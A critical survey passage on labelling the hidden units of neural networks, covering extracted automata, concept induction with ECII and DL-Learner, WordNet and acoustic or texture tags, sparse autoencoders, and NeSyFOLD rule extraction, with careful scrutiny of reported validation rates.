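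A network that accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's can be described with two states. The beginnings "a" and "ab" belong to the same state, because any ending that makes one acceptable does the same for the other. "aa" belongs to the other state, because it is already acceptable and "a" is not. Anyone can follow a string through these states by hand. Such a description can also reveal mistakes. Weiss and colleagues found short strings that some networks got wrong despite perfect test scores.

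The automaton gives one definite answer for every string, but it may still disagree with the network on strings that nobody compared. For some tasks, no finite automaton is perfect. Checking brackets nested to any depth, for example, requires unlimited counting, which a finite number of states cannot provide. For such tasks, Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract a series of growing automata and construct a grammar from the pattern of growth.

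The arrows of an extracted automaton are labelled with input symbols, which a reader can understand, but the states are only numbered. With two states, a reader soon sees that state 1 means, for example, "an even number of a's so far", but with fifty, somebody has to collect the strings that lead to each state and work out what they have in common.

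## Can a general or computed hierarchy replace a domain ontology?

With an extracted automaton, the reader has to work out what a group of examples has in common. Concept induction automates this by searching for an expression that fits the group and excludes other examples, but it needs a vocabulary to search. *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out that experts need a lot of time and money to build a hierarchy for a single task, and that general hierarchies such as WordNet, which arranges English words by meaning, may be too abstract or otherwise unsuitable.

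Researchers have tried two substitutes for a domain ontology. One is a general hierarchy so large that it probably contains most of the words they need. The other is a small hierarchy built from measurements of the inputs.

### Searching two million classes

DL-Learner starts with a very general expression and refines it step by step. For every candidate, it calls a reasoner to find which examples the candidate covers. Each call takes longer as the ontology grows, and a run needs many of them. According to *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, a single run on the ADE20K scenes with the SUMO vocabulary can easily take over two hours, and a thorough study of a network would need thousands of runs.

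ECII calls the reasoner only once per run, to list all the named classes each individual belongs to, and after that it just compares the lists. The list for road1, for example, might contain Road, Transitway and Object.

1. It builds small pieces of the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ), such as "a vehicle that is neither a truck nor a bus". By default, a piece contains at most three classes.
2. It scores each piece by how well it separates the objects in the positive pictures from those in the negative ones, and keeps the best 50.
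3. It joins up to three of these pieces with "or" and again keeps the best.
4. It puts a role in front, so that "a vehicle" becomes "a picture that contains a vehicle", and ranks the results by coverage. Shorter expressions win ties.

The table compares the two programs on four ontologies made from ADE20K scenes. Accuracy is the share of examples that an expression classifies correctly according to a full reasoner.

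| Statements in the ontology | DL-Learner: time | DL-Learner: accuracy | ECII: time | ECII: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 577 s | 0.926 | 2 s | 0.416 |
| 7,300 | 983 s | 1.000 | 21 s | 0.673 |
| 12,193 | stopped at 4,500 s | 0.375 | 51 s | 0.937 |
| 47,468 | stopped at 4,500 s | 0.375 | 116 s | not computed |

On the two smaller ontologies, ECII was much faster than DL-Learner but gave clearly worse answers. On the third, DL-Learner's best answer after 75 minutes was ∃imageContains.⊤, "the picture contains something", which is true of every picture. On the largest, the full reasoner could not even check ECII's answers within three hours. The Wikipedia hierarchy has about 40 times as many classes as that ontology has statements, so computing exact answers to compare with ECII's is probably infeasible.

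Some of ECII's errors probably come from how it handles "not". It counts an object as "not furniture" whenever furniture is missing from the object's list, but a full reasoner does so only if this follows from the ontology. An expression can therefore pass ECII's check and fail the full reasoner's stricter one. On the smallest scene ontology, ECII's quick score averaged 0.744, against 0.416 from the full reasoner. One-word labels such as "cross_walk" avoid this problem because they contain no "not".

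Of the two million classes, ECII builds its pieces only from those that have at least one member among the objects in the example pictures. Using all of them would be impractical, since two million classes would give about 4 × 10¹⁸ pieces of three classes each, whereas 500 give about 62 million. If annotators used 500 different words for the objects in the pictures, the candidates are the classes that match those words and the more general classes above them. The size of the hierarchy therefore mainly affects how many of the annotators' words match a class.

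ECII has a function that reduces a large hierarchy to the classes relevant to a dataset. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues mention it as a way to save computation in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### Where domain terms drop out

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine ECII with the Wikipedia hierarchy to label hidden units. Its experiment produced the crosswalk label. Of the 64 units in the layer, 20 got a label that passed the confirmation test, and 19 of those also passed the statistical comparison. The exception was "building". Of the pictures held back for the comparison, 81% of those found under "building" activated the unit, but so did 73% of the others.

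These results come from street and household scenes, and a specialised domain would lose terms at several points. The first is the matching of object names to classes, which requires identical spelling. A plant pathologist's "early blight lesion" would match only if the hierarchy had a class with exactly that name. Otherwise, the search would continue as if the picture contained no lesion. Allowing one letter of difference would match some misspelled names correctly, but it would also match "car" with "cat". A collection without object lists would lose every term.

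An encyclopedia's categories are also mostly names of things, not of lines or textures, which is one reason Dalal and colleagues analysed only a layer near the output. They describe their choice of background knowledge as mostly a matter of convenience, and warn that even in this layer, activations may partly depend on contrast, colour or the position of lines. If a unit responds to vertical lines, the search can still return "skyscraper", and testing the label on pictures of skyscrapers will then confirm it.

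### A second set of scenes

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* repeats the procedure with a different network and image collection, InceptionV3 and SUN2012. The SUN2012 annotations cover over 3,800 kinds of object. The researchers trained the network on ten kinds of scene, and it classified 92.7% of the validation pictures correctly. They used 793 test pictures to find labels for the 64 units of the dense layer. For each label, they collected up to 100 pictures from Google Images and used 80% of them for the confirmation test.

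Labels for 32 units passed, and 29 of these also passed the statistical comparison. The researchers contrast the 32 with 19 for ADE20K, but that 19 includes only units whose labels also passed the statistical comparison. The count rose from 20 to 32 without the statistical comparison, or from 19 to 29 with it.

That is still an improvement, and it shows that the method doesn't depend on one network or one set of photographs. But it is weak evidence that the method works in other domains, because nine of the ten scene categories are the same as in the ADE20K experiment, with snowy mountains replacing conference rooms, and the hierarchy needed hardly any new words.

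Many of the labels also reveal little about how the network recognises a scene. Six of the 32 are "snowy_mountain", another is "snow, mountain", and four more contain "skyscraper" or "bedroom". These are all scene categories that the network learned to output. Units just before the output respond to them, as expected, but this doesn't explain what makes the network decide on "snowy mountain". "Crosswalk" is more informative, since its unit was activated by 81% of the pictures for that label and only 23% of the others. "Fence" is less informative because the figures for its unit were 99% and 78%.

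Five of the 32 labels would have failed the 80% rule on the pictures held back for the statistical comparison, including "bedroom, duvet", which fell from 85% to 65%. With about 20 pictures per label, a few such drops are to be expected. If a label had to reach 80% on both sets of pictures and pass the statistical comparison, 25 of the 64 units would remain.

Generalisation again contributed little. An annotator could have written even the broadest of the 32 labels, which are "plant", "city" and "field".

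### News topics and WordNet

Text looks like an easier case because no annotator has to list the words in an article. Dalal and colleagues describe a study of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that sorts short news items into four topics (World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology) with about 90% accuracy. The researchers analysed a layer of 64 units near the network's output.

For each unit, they took the articles that activated it most strongly and picked out the nouns that were frequent in them but not in articles generally. They removed nouns that were also common in articles that activated the unit weakly, then looked up the rest in WordNet, choosing the most common meaning if a word had several. They didn't use ECII or search for class expressions.

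This step mislabelled some units. Several got the label "oil, lipid", apparently because the look-up treated the oil in business articles as a fatty substance. "Stocks, framework" seems to have come from wooden stocks, not shares. Another unit became "space, attribute", presumably because of articles about spaceflight. A general hierarchy contains all these words, but a word's most common meaning in English may not be its meaning in the domain, and generalising from the wrong meaning produces the wrong label. The chapter also warns that WordNet may lack specialised terms. *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis* (2024) reports a similar problem. It uses WordNet to name groups of related classes automatically, but lets users correct the names because some do not express well what the members of a group share.

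After discarding units that never activated or had no usable WordNet entry, the researchers had 53 candidates. They used GPT-4, a large language model, to generate 20 sentences containing each candidate's label and 20 without it. The confirmation test used half of the sentences, so the required 80% meant eight sentences out of ten. Labels for 31 units passed. On the other half of the sentences, 25 of these labels reached 80% again, and 23 of those also passed the statistical comparison.

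"Space, attribute" was among the 23. The two "lipid" labels that passed the first round did not reach 80% in the second, but the test is not designed to catch wrong meanings, since a sentence about crude oil contains the word "oil" whichever meaning WordNet assigns to it. The test was also easier to pass because the sentences with and without a label differed so much in topic. For "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad", the examples without the label are about a university's weather forecasts and a drug trial, so a unit that responds to any report of war would pass just as well as one that responds to Baghdad.

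### Tags computed from sound

Audio has neither a list of objects nor a ready supply of words, so Das and Hitzler (2026) computed the tags in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*. They cut recordings into three-second clips and used standard software to extract 57 acoustic features from each. They then chose eight features and gave each a word for low values and another for high values, based on how the research literature relates the measurements to what people hear.

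| Measurement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal energy | Soft | Loud |
| Centre of the frequency spectrum | Dark | Bright |
| Spread of the frequency spectrum | Pure | Rich |
| How often the waveform changes sign | Smooth | Noisy |

These are four of the eight pairs. A clip gets the low tag if its value is in the lowest quarter of the training clips and the high tag if it is in the highest. Clips in between get neither, so "not Rich" covers about three quarters of the clips and "Pure" only one quarter. The researchers wrote the tags into an ontology with no hierarchy and ran DL-Learner on it.

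They did this for two networks, one that distinguishes five music genres (94% accuracy) and one that distinguishes five instruments (81%). A typical result is Bright ⊓ ¬Rich for a unit of the genre network, which means that the unit responds to clips whose energy lies mostly at high frequencies and is not spread widely. Six of ten new clips that fitted this description activated the unit, compared with one of ten that did not fit it.

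However, the networks took the same 57 features as input, not recordings, so the tags are coarse versions of what the networks received. The study is therefore closer to explaining a classifier for tabular data than one for sound, and it is still unclear how well such tags would fit a network trained on raw audio.

Das and Hitzler compare their results with those of the image and text studies and find the share of validated units "in a comparable range". The table also lists what each study needed besides the class labels used to train its network.

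| Network | Validated units | What linked the inputs to names | New inputs for the tests | Share that had to activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 19 of 64 | Annotators' object lists | Google Images | 80% |
| SUN2012 scenes | 29 of 64 | Annotators' object lists | Google Images | 80% |
| News topics | 23 of 64 | Words in the articles | Sentences from GPT-4 | 80% |
| Music genres | 7 of 32 | Acoustic measurements | A different music collection | 50% |
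| Instruments | 9 of 32 | Acoustic measurements | Held-back recordings | 50% |

The last column makes the comparison doubtful. With an 80% requirement, only one genre unit and two instrument units would have passed the confirmation test. In the other direction, the audio study counted a unit as active only above 60% of its maximum, while the scene studies may have counted any activation above zero. Each audio percentage is based on only ten clips. The label "Crisp and Smooth" for a genre unit passed with seven of ten clips, but the next set showed no clear difference between clips that fitted the label and those that did not (p = 0.56).

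### A hierarchy of measured intervals

Dalal and colleagues also replaced object lists with measurements in their study of crop-image classifiers. They examined parts of the picture that may not contain a nameable object. Earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on whole photographs could often classify a 20-by-20-pixel patch taken from a corner or the centre. On WeedCrop, a two-class collection, the classifiers got 91% of such patches right on average, although class imbalance explains part of results like this. Dalal and colleagues looked for what the units inside the classifiers respond to in these patches.

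It covers five collections, five patch positions and four convolutional networks, each at three depths (mid, mid-deep and deep). The procedure has six steps.

1. **Choosing units.** The researchers averaged each channel's activation over the patch to get one number. They dropped the quarter of the channels whose activation varied least, kept the 100 most closely correlated with the network's confidence, and from these took the 50 that varied most. In the deepest layer of ResNet50V2, this reduced 2,048 units to 50.
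2. **Measuring patches.** A program named UDAT calculates 4,041 numbers for each patch. The researchers used the 338 that describe the patch directly, and left out those that describe a transformed version of it, such as the frequencies in an edge map. The 338 descriptors belong to 13 families, including edge statistics, several kinds of texture, and colour.
3. **Cutting the values into intervals.** They divided the range of each descriptor, from its lowest to its highest value, into intervals of equal width.
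4. **Writing OWL.** Each interval became a class, placed under a broader class for its descriptor. Each patch became an individual, linked by one role per descriptor to a value in the appropriate interval.
5. **Searching.** For each unit and each family, patches with at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation were the positive examples, and patches with a low but non-zero activation were the negative ones. DL-Learner had 60 seconds per search, and the researchers kept only its best expression.
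6. **Testing.** They checked the expression on the 30% of the patches that they had kept out of the search.

The results have the general form Image ⊓ ∃hasFeature.FeatureRange. With the study's own example of an interval, this becomes

Image ⊓ ∃hasGaborFilters_Bin2.[0.105, 0.150]

which means "a patch whose third Gabor value lies between 0.105 and 0.150". Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, so the expression describes a certain amount of stripy texture at one scale. This is an illustration of the form, not the label of a particular unit. To know whether 0.105 is a little or a lot, a reader also has to know the usual values for these patches. The study reports its findings as rates for families, depths and collections, so a reader learns how often Gabor descriptors passed the test but not which stripes any unit responds to.

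Equal-width intervals have a drawback that the quarters in the audio study avoid. A single extreme patch stretches the range, which may leave most of the other patches in one interval, with nothing to distinguish them. The researchers also used the held-out patches to set the ends of each range. This probably did little harm, because they didn't use those patches' activations to set them, but Das and Hitzler avoided the issue by using only training clips.

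### From 105,000 cases to 13,164

Each case pairs one unit with one descriptor family. There are 84 combinations of layer and family, 50 units for each, and 25 combinations of collection and patch position, which makes 105,000 cases.

| Stage | Cases left | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 105,000 | 100% |
| DL-Learner found an expression | 77,027 | 73.4% |
| The expression named usable intervals | 60,941 | 58.0% |
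| Enough held-out patches for a test | 48,013 | 45.7% |
| Activation significantly higher for matching patches | 22,332 | 21.3% |
| The difference was also at least medium-sized | 13,164 | 12.5% |

The headline rate of 27.4% is 13,164 of the 48,013 cases tested. Those 13,164 are 12.5% of everything the researchers tried. Both rates are correct, but someone using the method on a new network should expect a result closer to the lower one, and even that rate comes after a selection that favours active units.

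"Medium-sized" refers to Cliff's delta, which compares every matching patch with every non-matching one. It is the share of pairs in which the matching patch has the higher activation minus the share in which the non-matching patch does. The study required at least 0.33, which without ties means that the matching patch has the higher activation in about two pairs in three. This requirement also removes some of the chance findings that so many tests would produce. For "cross_walk", by contrast, four out of five pictures had to activate the unit. A validated expression in this study describes a tendency, and many matching patches may hardly activate the unit.

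The standard also affected the collections differently. Only 36% of the significant differences for Cassava were large enough, whereas 1,641 of 1,642 were for WeedCrop. This is probably because WeedCrop often provided few patches for a test (the minimum was three in each group), so only a large difference could be significant. The rates for the collections, from 19.2% for Cassava to 40.5% for Sugarcane, are therefore hard to compare. They also did not rise consistently with the classifiers' ability to recognise patches, which was only moderate for Sugarcane despite its having the highest rate.

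### Which layers and which descriptors

The rate fell from 40.2% in the mid layers to 26.9% in the mid-deep layers and 12.0% in the deep layers. This fits the idea that deeper units respond to things texture formulas don't capture. The formulas complement the Wikipedia hierarchy, whose nouns suit the layers near the output.

Three families did best. Edge statistics passed in 64.5% of their tests, Gabor filters in 60.9%, and Tamura features, which approximate how coarse or directional a texture looks, in 48.5%. But the researchers tested edge and Gabor descriptors only in the mid layers, so their high rates may partly be due to the depth, and they may also have raised the overall rate for those layers. Tamura features offer a fairer comparison because they were tested at every depth. Their rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%, a gentler decline than in the overall figures.

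This imbalance arose because the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a large language model, to decide which families to test in which layers, and ran only the combinations that it marked "test". That left 84 of the 156 possible combinations of layer and family. The selection was based on theoretical reasons drawn from general knowledge about convolutional networks, for instance that simple visual properties matter in early layers, so the experiment can't test that assumption.

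The selection also left a large gap, because the model recommended colour and overall brightness only for early layers. The study did not include those layers, so the researchers tested neither family. Colour is one of the first things to check in a classifier that may be recognising fields by their soil, and it needs no more annotation than texture.

Zernike moments, which describe how brightness is distributed across a patch, failed completely. All 7,759 searches that returned anything returned "Thing", the class that contains everything. This resembles DL-Learner's "the picture contains something" on the larger scene ontologies, and the cause may be similar, since Zernike moments are the largest family, with 72 descriptors, and each search was limited to a minute. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Haralick texture features, with 28 descriptors, produced only 138 testable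 cases, all from one collection and one patch position, while a family with 48 descriptors produced results throughout.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, and also that an association between a descriptor and a unit does not show that the descriptor influences the classification. The study also calls the validated units "context-sensitive", which is questionable because a unit that responds to edges in a patch of background presumably responds to edges on a leaf too. Showing that a unit represents the background in particular would require comparing background patches with patches of the plant.

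### "High edge variance" or "leaf blight"

The measured hierarchy works in layers where nouns are of little use, but it can't provide the expert's vocabulary. "High edge variance" could describe a blighted leaf, gravel or dry straw. "Leaf blight" is a judgement that people learn to make from many examples, and none of the 338 formulas defines it. Somebody would have to mark blight on enough patches to find out which combinations of intervals go with it, which is the annotation work the method was meant to avoid.

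Better names can close part of this gap. "Bright and not rich" is easier to read than a spectral centroid in the top quarter, and one could similarly translate texture intervals into words such as "coarse" or "streaky". This takes an afternoon instead of an annotation campaign, but the words still describe how the patch looks, not what is in it.

Describing appearance may be enough to find faults in a network. If a disease classifier depends on coarse texture in the corners of its pictures, its developers have a reason to worry even if they can't tell whether the texture is gravel or straw. They can test the suspicion by smoothing the corners by a known amount and running the network again. Dalal and colleagues propose experiments of this kind as future work. A similar test for "leaf blight" would require adding the disease to a photograph, or removing it, without changing anything else.

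## Can concepts be found inside the network?

A network that can tell blighted leaves from healthy ones must produce different activations for them, even if no formula defines blight. The activations may therefore already contain the concept, without an annotator having to supply it. The concept need not be in a single unit. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work by Fong and colleagues in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than one unit did.

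A layer of 512 units represents each input as 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. A weighted combination of units is a direction in that space. Methods for finding concepts without labels look for points that lie close together, or for directions that recur across many inputs. The results are latent features, which have no names at first.

### Clusters and parts

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for clusters.

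1. It takes pictures of one class, such as zebras, and cuts each into segments at several resolutions.
2. It runs the segments through the network and records a layer's activations.
3. It groups segments with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept.
4. It scores each candidate with a method named TCAV.

TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the activations of the candidate's segments from those of other pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. TCAV then shifts the activations of the zebra pictures slightly in this direction and counts how often the network's score for "zebra" rises. If it rises for 90 of 100 pictures, the concept's TCAV score is 0.9.

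A group might consist of forty striped patches, which anyone would name "stripes", or of forty patches with nothing obvious in common. Lee and colleagues point out that a person has to inspect the groups because they come without labels. The segments also limit what ACE can find, because some features, such as blur or a tilted camera, affect the whole picture and have no segment of their own.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such groups help people predict a network's output. Its 465 participants saw pictures with the network's predictions and, except presumably in the baseline group, an explanation. They then had to predict the network's output for new pictures. Averaged over three sessions, participants with ACE explanations were right 68.7% of the time for huskies and wolves, against 68.2% in the baseline group. They did worse than the baseline group for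 otters and beavers (85.5% against 89.0%) and for two kinds of fox (80.0% against 85.7%). These figures need an independent check because the researchers were comparing ACE with their own method, but they give no sign that unnamed clusters helped participants.

Clustering puts each segment in one group, although a segment can show both grass and a hoof. Non-negative factorisation allows mixtures. It starts with a table A that has a row for each piece of a picture and a column for each unit, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to A:

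A ≈ U · V

Each row of V is a part, and U records how much of each part a piece contains. Suppose V has the parts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A piece with the activations (4, 3, 3) is twice the first part plus the second. Parts can be added but not subtracted, so each one tends to correspond to something present in the picture. CRAFT (Fel et al., 2023) applies this idea recursively and then perturbs the parts to measure how much the prediction depends on each.

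### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods usually return a modest number of concepts, but a network may need many more concepts than it has units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a network can represent them through superposition, storing many features as overlapping directions in a limited number of dimensions. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

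A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping directions. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give its standard form. For an activation vector x, it computes

a = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

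ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector a contains the strengths of the latent features, of which there are usually more than there are numbers in x. The columns of W_dec are their directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The b terms are constants that training adjusts along with the weights W. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. A larger λ makes the description sparser and the reconstruction worse.

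Take a layer of two units, and suppose that its activations for three inputs are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants in the reconstruction are zero. It can reconstruct the third input in several ways. With λ = 0.1, the losses are:

| Strengths (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
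| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Using the third feature alone incurs a smaller penalty than using the other two together. The best solution also slightly understates the third feature's strength, because doing so reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. An explanation in terms of latent features therefore describes the reconstruction and omits whatever the reconstruction misses.

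The example also shows why an inactive feature is hard to interpret. If feature 1 represents "wheel" and feature 3 represents "wheel with spokes", feature 1 is inactive for a picture of a wheel with spokes, which researchers call feature absorption. The picture would then meet the condition "not wheel" in a rule.

A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each input. A feature can then be inactive just because k others scored higher.

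### From strengths to true and false

A rule needs predicates, so each strength or activation needs a cut-off. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, work directly with the units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a unit, also known as a filter, produces a grid of numbers, one for each area of the picture. The researchers reduce the grid to a single number aₖ by taking the square root of the sum of its squares, and set the cut-off for unit k at

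θₖ = 0.6 · mean(aₖ) + 0.7 · standard deviation(aₖ)

over the training pictures. If a unit has the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 on five pictures, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2.1 and the cut-off is about 2.7. Only the last picture makes the predicate true.

This step reduces each response to whether it passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is between 2.6 and 2.8, the step treats 2.6 the same as 0 and 2.8 the same as 20, but separates 2.6 from 2.8. It also discards the position of the response, so a rule can require a lamp and a bed but not a lamp beside the bed. Finally, it discards weak responses that miss their cut-offs, although the network's later layers can add up many of them.

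Binarising costs no accuracy if, as in Chan and colleagues' binarised network, the final layer uses only the signs of the activations.

A predicate can be true and still have little to do with the prediction. Geng and colleagues look for the features that matter to the prediction among the values that enter a network's final layer. For each picture, they multiply every value by its weight for the predicted class and sort the results. They then add these contributions to the scores of all classes, largest first, until the predicted class has the highest score. The values added by that point are the selected features. The cut-off for a feature with a positive value is the lowest value it had in any picture of that class for which it was selected.

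In four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the median number of selected features ranged from one (ResNet-50) to seven (Swin-T). Many features were active far more often than they were selected. For one class in a vision transformer, a feature was active in 78.1% of the pictures but selected in only 10.0%. This is partly because a single picture with an unusually low value lowers the cut-off for the whole class. Going by the medians for the four networks, a list of the active features would be about twice as long as a list of the selected ones.

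The cut-offs transferred well to new pictures. Between 98.6% and 99.5% of the selected features already had a predicate for that class, and 97.4% to 98.9% of these passed the old cut-off. However, the selected sets are sufficient in a narrow sense. Keeping those features and setting all others to zero preserves the prediction, but doing so also removes every feature that favoured another class.

### Learning rules with exceptions

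NeSyFOLD turns the binarised units into a table with a row for each training picture and a column for each unit, and passes it to the rule learner FOLD-SE-M. Its rules have the form "birds fly, unless they are penguins." The learner first looks for conditions that cover many examples of a class and few examples outside it. It then finds exceptions by swapping the roles of the two groups and learning what the wrongly covered examples have in common.

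Suppose that unit 54 is active for 90 bathrooms and 10 bedrooms. The learner accepts the rule "bathroom if 54" if ten errors for 90 correct cases are within a limit set by the user. It then looks for an exception, with the ten bedrooms as the examples to cover and the 90 bathrooms as the ones to avoid. If unit 3 is active for all ten bedrooms and no bathroom, it becomes the exception, and the rule becomes "bathroom if 54 and not 3".

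The numbers in this example are invented, but the paper shows a raw rule of just this kind:

target(X, '2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).

Picture X belongs to class 2 ("bathroom") if unit 54 is active, unit 3 is not, and the exception ab1, which has its own rule, does not apply. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class, so a later rule takes effect only if no earlier rule applies.

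The rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional one. Padalkar and colleagues tested them on VGG16, a standard convolutional network, using photographs of rooms and roads and of German traffic signs. They also retrained each network with a technique that associates each class with a few strongly active units, then extracted rules again. The table gives averages over five runs. Size is the total number of predicates in the rules, counting repeats.

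| Pictures | Network correct | Rules correct | Fidelity | Size | Fidelity after retraining | Size after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

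The rules are a fair summary of the network for bathrooms and bedrooms. When the task has ten kinds of room, they predict a different class from the network on more than half of the pictures, so they are not a reliable explanation of it. For the ten-class task, the researchers learned the rules from only the 10% of pictures in each class on which the network was most confident.

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the growing loss to binarisation, since more classes require more units. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, because the rules did better on 43 traffic signs than on five kinds of room. The learner may also contribute, because it receives only the binarised table, not the weights of the layers it replaces, and so can build an accurate rule on a unit those layers don't use.

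Retraining makes the rule sets much smaller, but it also changes the network. The short rules explain the retrained network, so they don't help someone who has to explain a network that is already in use.

Two follow-up papers address the same losses. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups units with similar grids before binarising them. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover accuracy by training class-specific units.

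### Where the names came from

In NeSyFOLD's readable version of the rule, unit 54 is named "bathtub" and unit 3 "bed". The names come from ADE20K, an image dataset in which annotators marked by hand which object each pixel belongs to. For each unit in the rules, the researchers took the ten pictures with the strongest response, kept only the responding area, and calculated how much of it each marked object covered. The unit's label consists of the best-scoring object and any others whose scores fall within a chosen margin of it.

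Finding the units requires no labels, but naming them requires such masks, which a domain without an ontology usually lacks too. The method is also somewhat biased toward large objects because it divides by the responding area alone. A wall that fills half the picture can therefore outscore a small tap that triggered the response.

The researchers checked the labels by looking at the responding areas in test pictures, and counted a label as correct if at least one of its objects was visible. They acknowledge that longer labels did better as a result.

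Padalkar and colleagues suggest generating the masks with a segmentation program or naming the units by hand. Naming by hand is realistic when there are few units. The rules for two kinds of room contain 16 different units, or eight after retraining, so looking at ten pictures per unit means looking at 160 pictures at most. The rules for traffic signs contain 206 units, or 58 after retraining.

### Better accuracy, different network

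Vision transformers are harder to explain in this way. They cut a picture into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, so their units rarely specialise in one kind of object. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) replaces the final layer with a new one of 128 units and trains the modified network to activate similar units for pictures of the same class, keep activations close to 0 or 1, and activate few units at once. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over these units.

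| Pictures | Ordinary transformer correct | Modified network with rules correct | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

These results are much better than NeSyFOLD's, but the rules are part of a new classifier and do not explain the ordinary transformer. Padalkar and Gupta do not report the rules' fidelity to that transformer, and for ten kinds of room it can't be high. One classifier is right on 94% of the pictures and the other on 76%, so they must disagree on at least 18%.

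Even for the new classifier, the rules explain little. Each of these tasks has one rule per class, with hardly more than one predicate per rule. Training used the class labels to make the new layer respond similarly to pictures of the same class, so a unit can mean little more than "this is a bedroom". In that case, the rule "bedroom if unit 106 is active" only repeats a decision the network has already made. Padalkar and colleagues measure readability by the size of the rule set in both papers, but a rule set can also be small because the units already encode the classes.

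### What is an unnamed rule good for?

NeSyFOLD's interpreter can classify pictures with a rule such as "bathroom if 54 and not 3", and labelling the predicates doesn't change the result. The program s(CASP) can also list which rule applied to a picture and which predicates made that rule true.

Unnamed rules are useful for auditing as well. VGG16 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and the rules for two kinds of room reduce these to 16 candidates. The first rules in the list cover the most pictures, so Padalkar and colleagues recommend checking those for biases. An auditor can view the pictures that activate unit 54, or switch the unit off and see which predictions change. Switching it off shows whether the network itself depends on the unit or only the rules do.

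The rules could plausibly also be used to detect changes in the pictures, although NeSyFOLD's experiments do not test this. If a rule applied to 30% of last year's pictures but applies to 5% of this year's, something about the pictures has changed, and a user can see this without knowing what unit 54 responds to. This works as long as the network stays the same. If the network is retrained from scratch, unit 54 may respond to something else, and even latent features can differ between training runs.

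Readers can't tell from the rule whether the network has a good reason for its answer. Unit 54 might respond to bathtubs, white tiles or an estate agent's watermark, and the rule would be identical in each case. Readers can dispute "no bathtub, so not a bathroom", but they have no basis for disputing "54 is inactive". They also can't apply the rule by looking at a picture, or write a new one. Padalkar and colleagues suggest recognising beaches with "beach if sand and water", without retraining the network, but whoever writes that rule has to know which units respond to sand and water.

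Pictures can partly replace names for predicates. Geng and colleagues blur the area of a picture that seems to activate a predicate, and enlarge the blur until the predicate becomes false. The blurred area shows what the predicate depended on in that picture. Participants who saw these explanations predicted the network's outputs better than those who saw ACE or CRAFT explanations in all three comparisons, and the difference was significant in two. A person still has to compare the blurred areas across many pictures to guess what they have in common.

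### Does one latent feature match one concept?

A unit can be named accurately only if it responds to a single thing. Of the three units in Padalkar and Gupta's rules for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, one consistently responded to beds. The other two responded to mixed features, even though training had encouraged sparse activations. The labelling method named one unit in these rules "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range". In one of the networks that Geng and colleagues examined, a single feature was selected in at least 1% of the pictures in 534 of the 1,000 classes. A feature this common could represent one very general property or a mixture of many specific ones.

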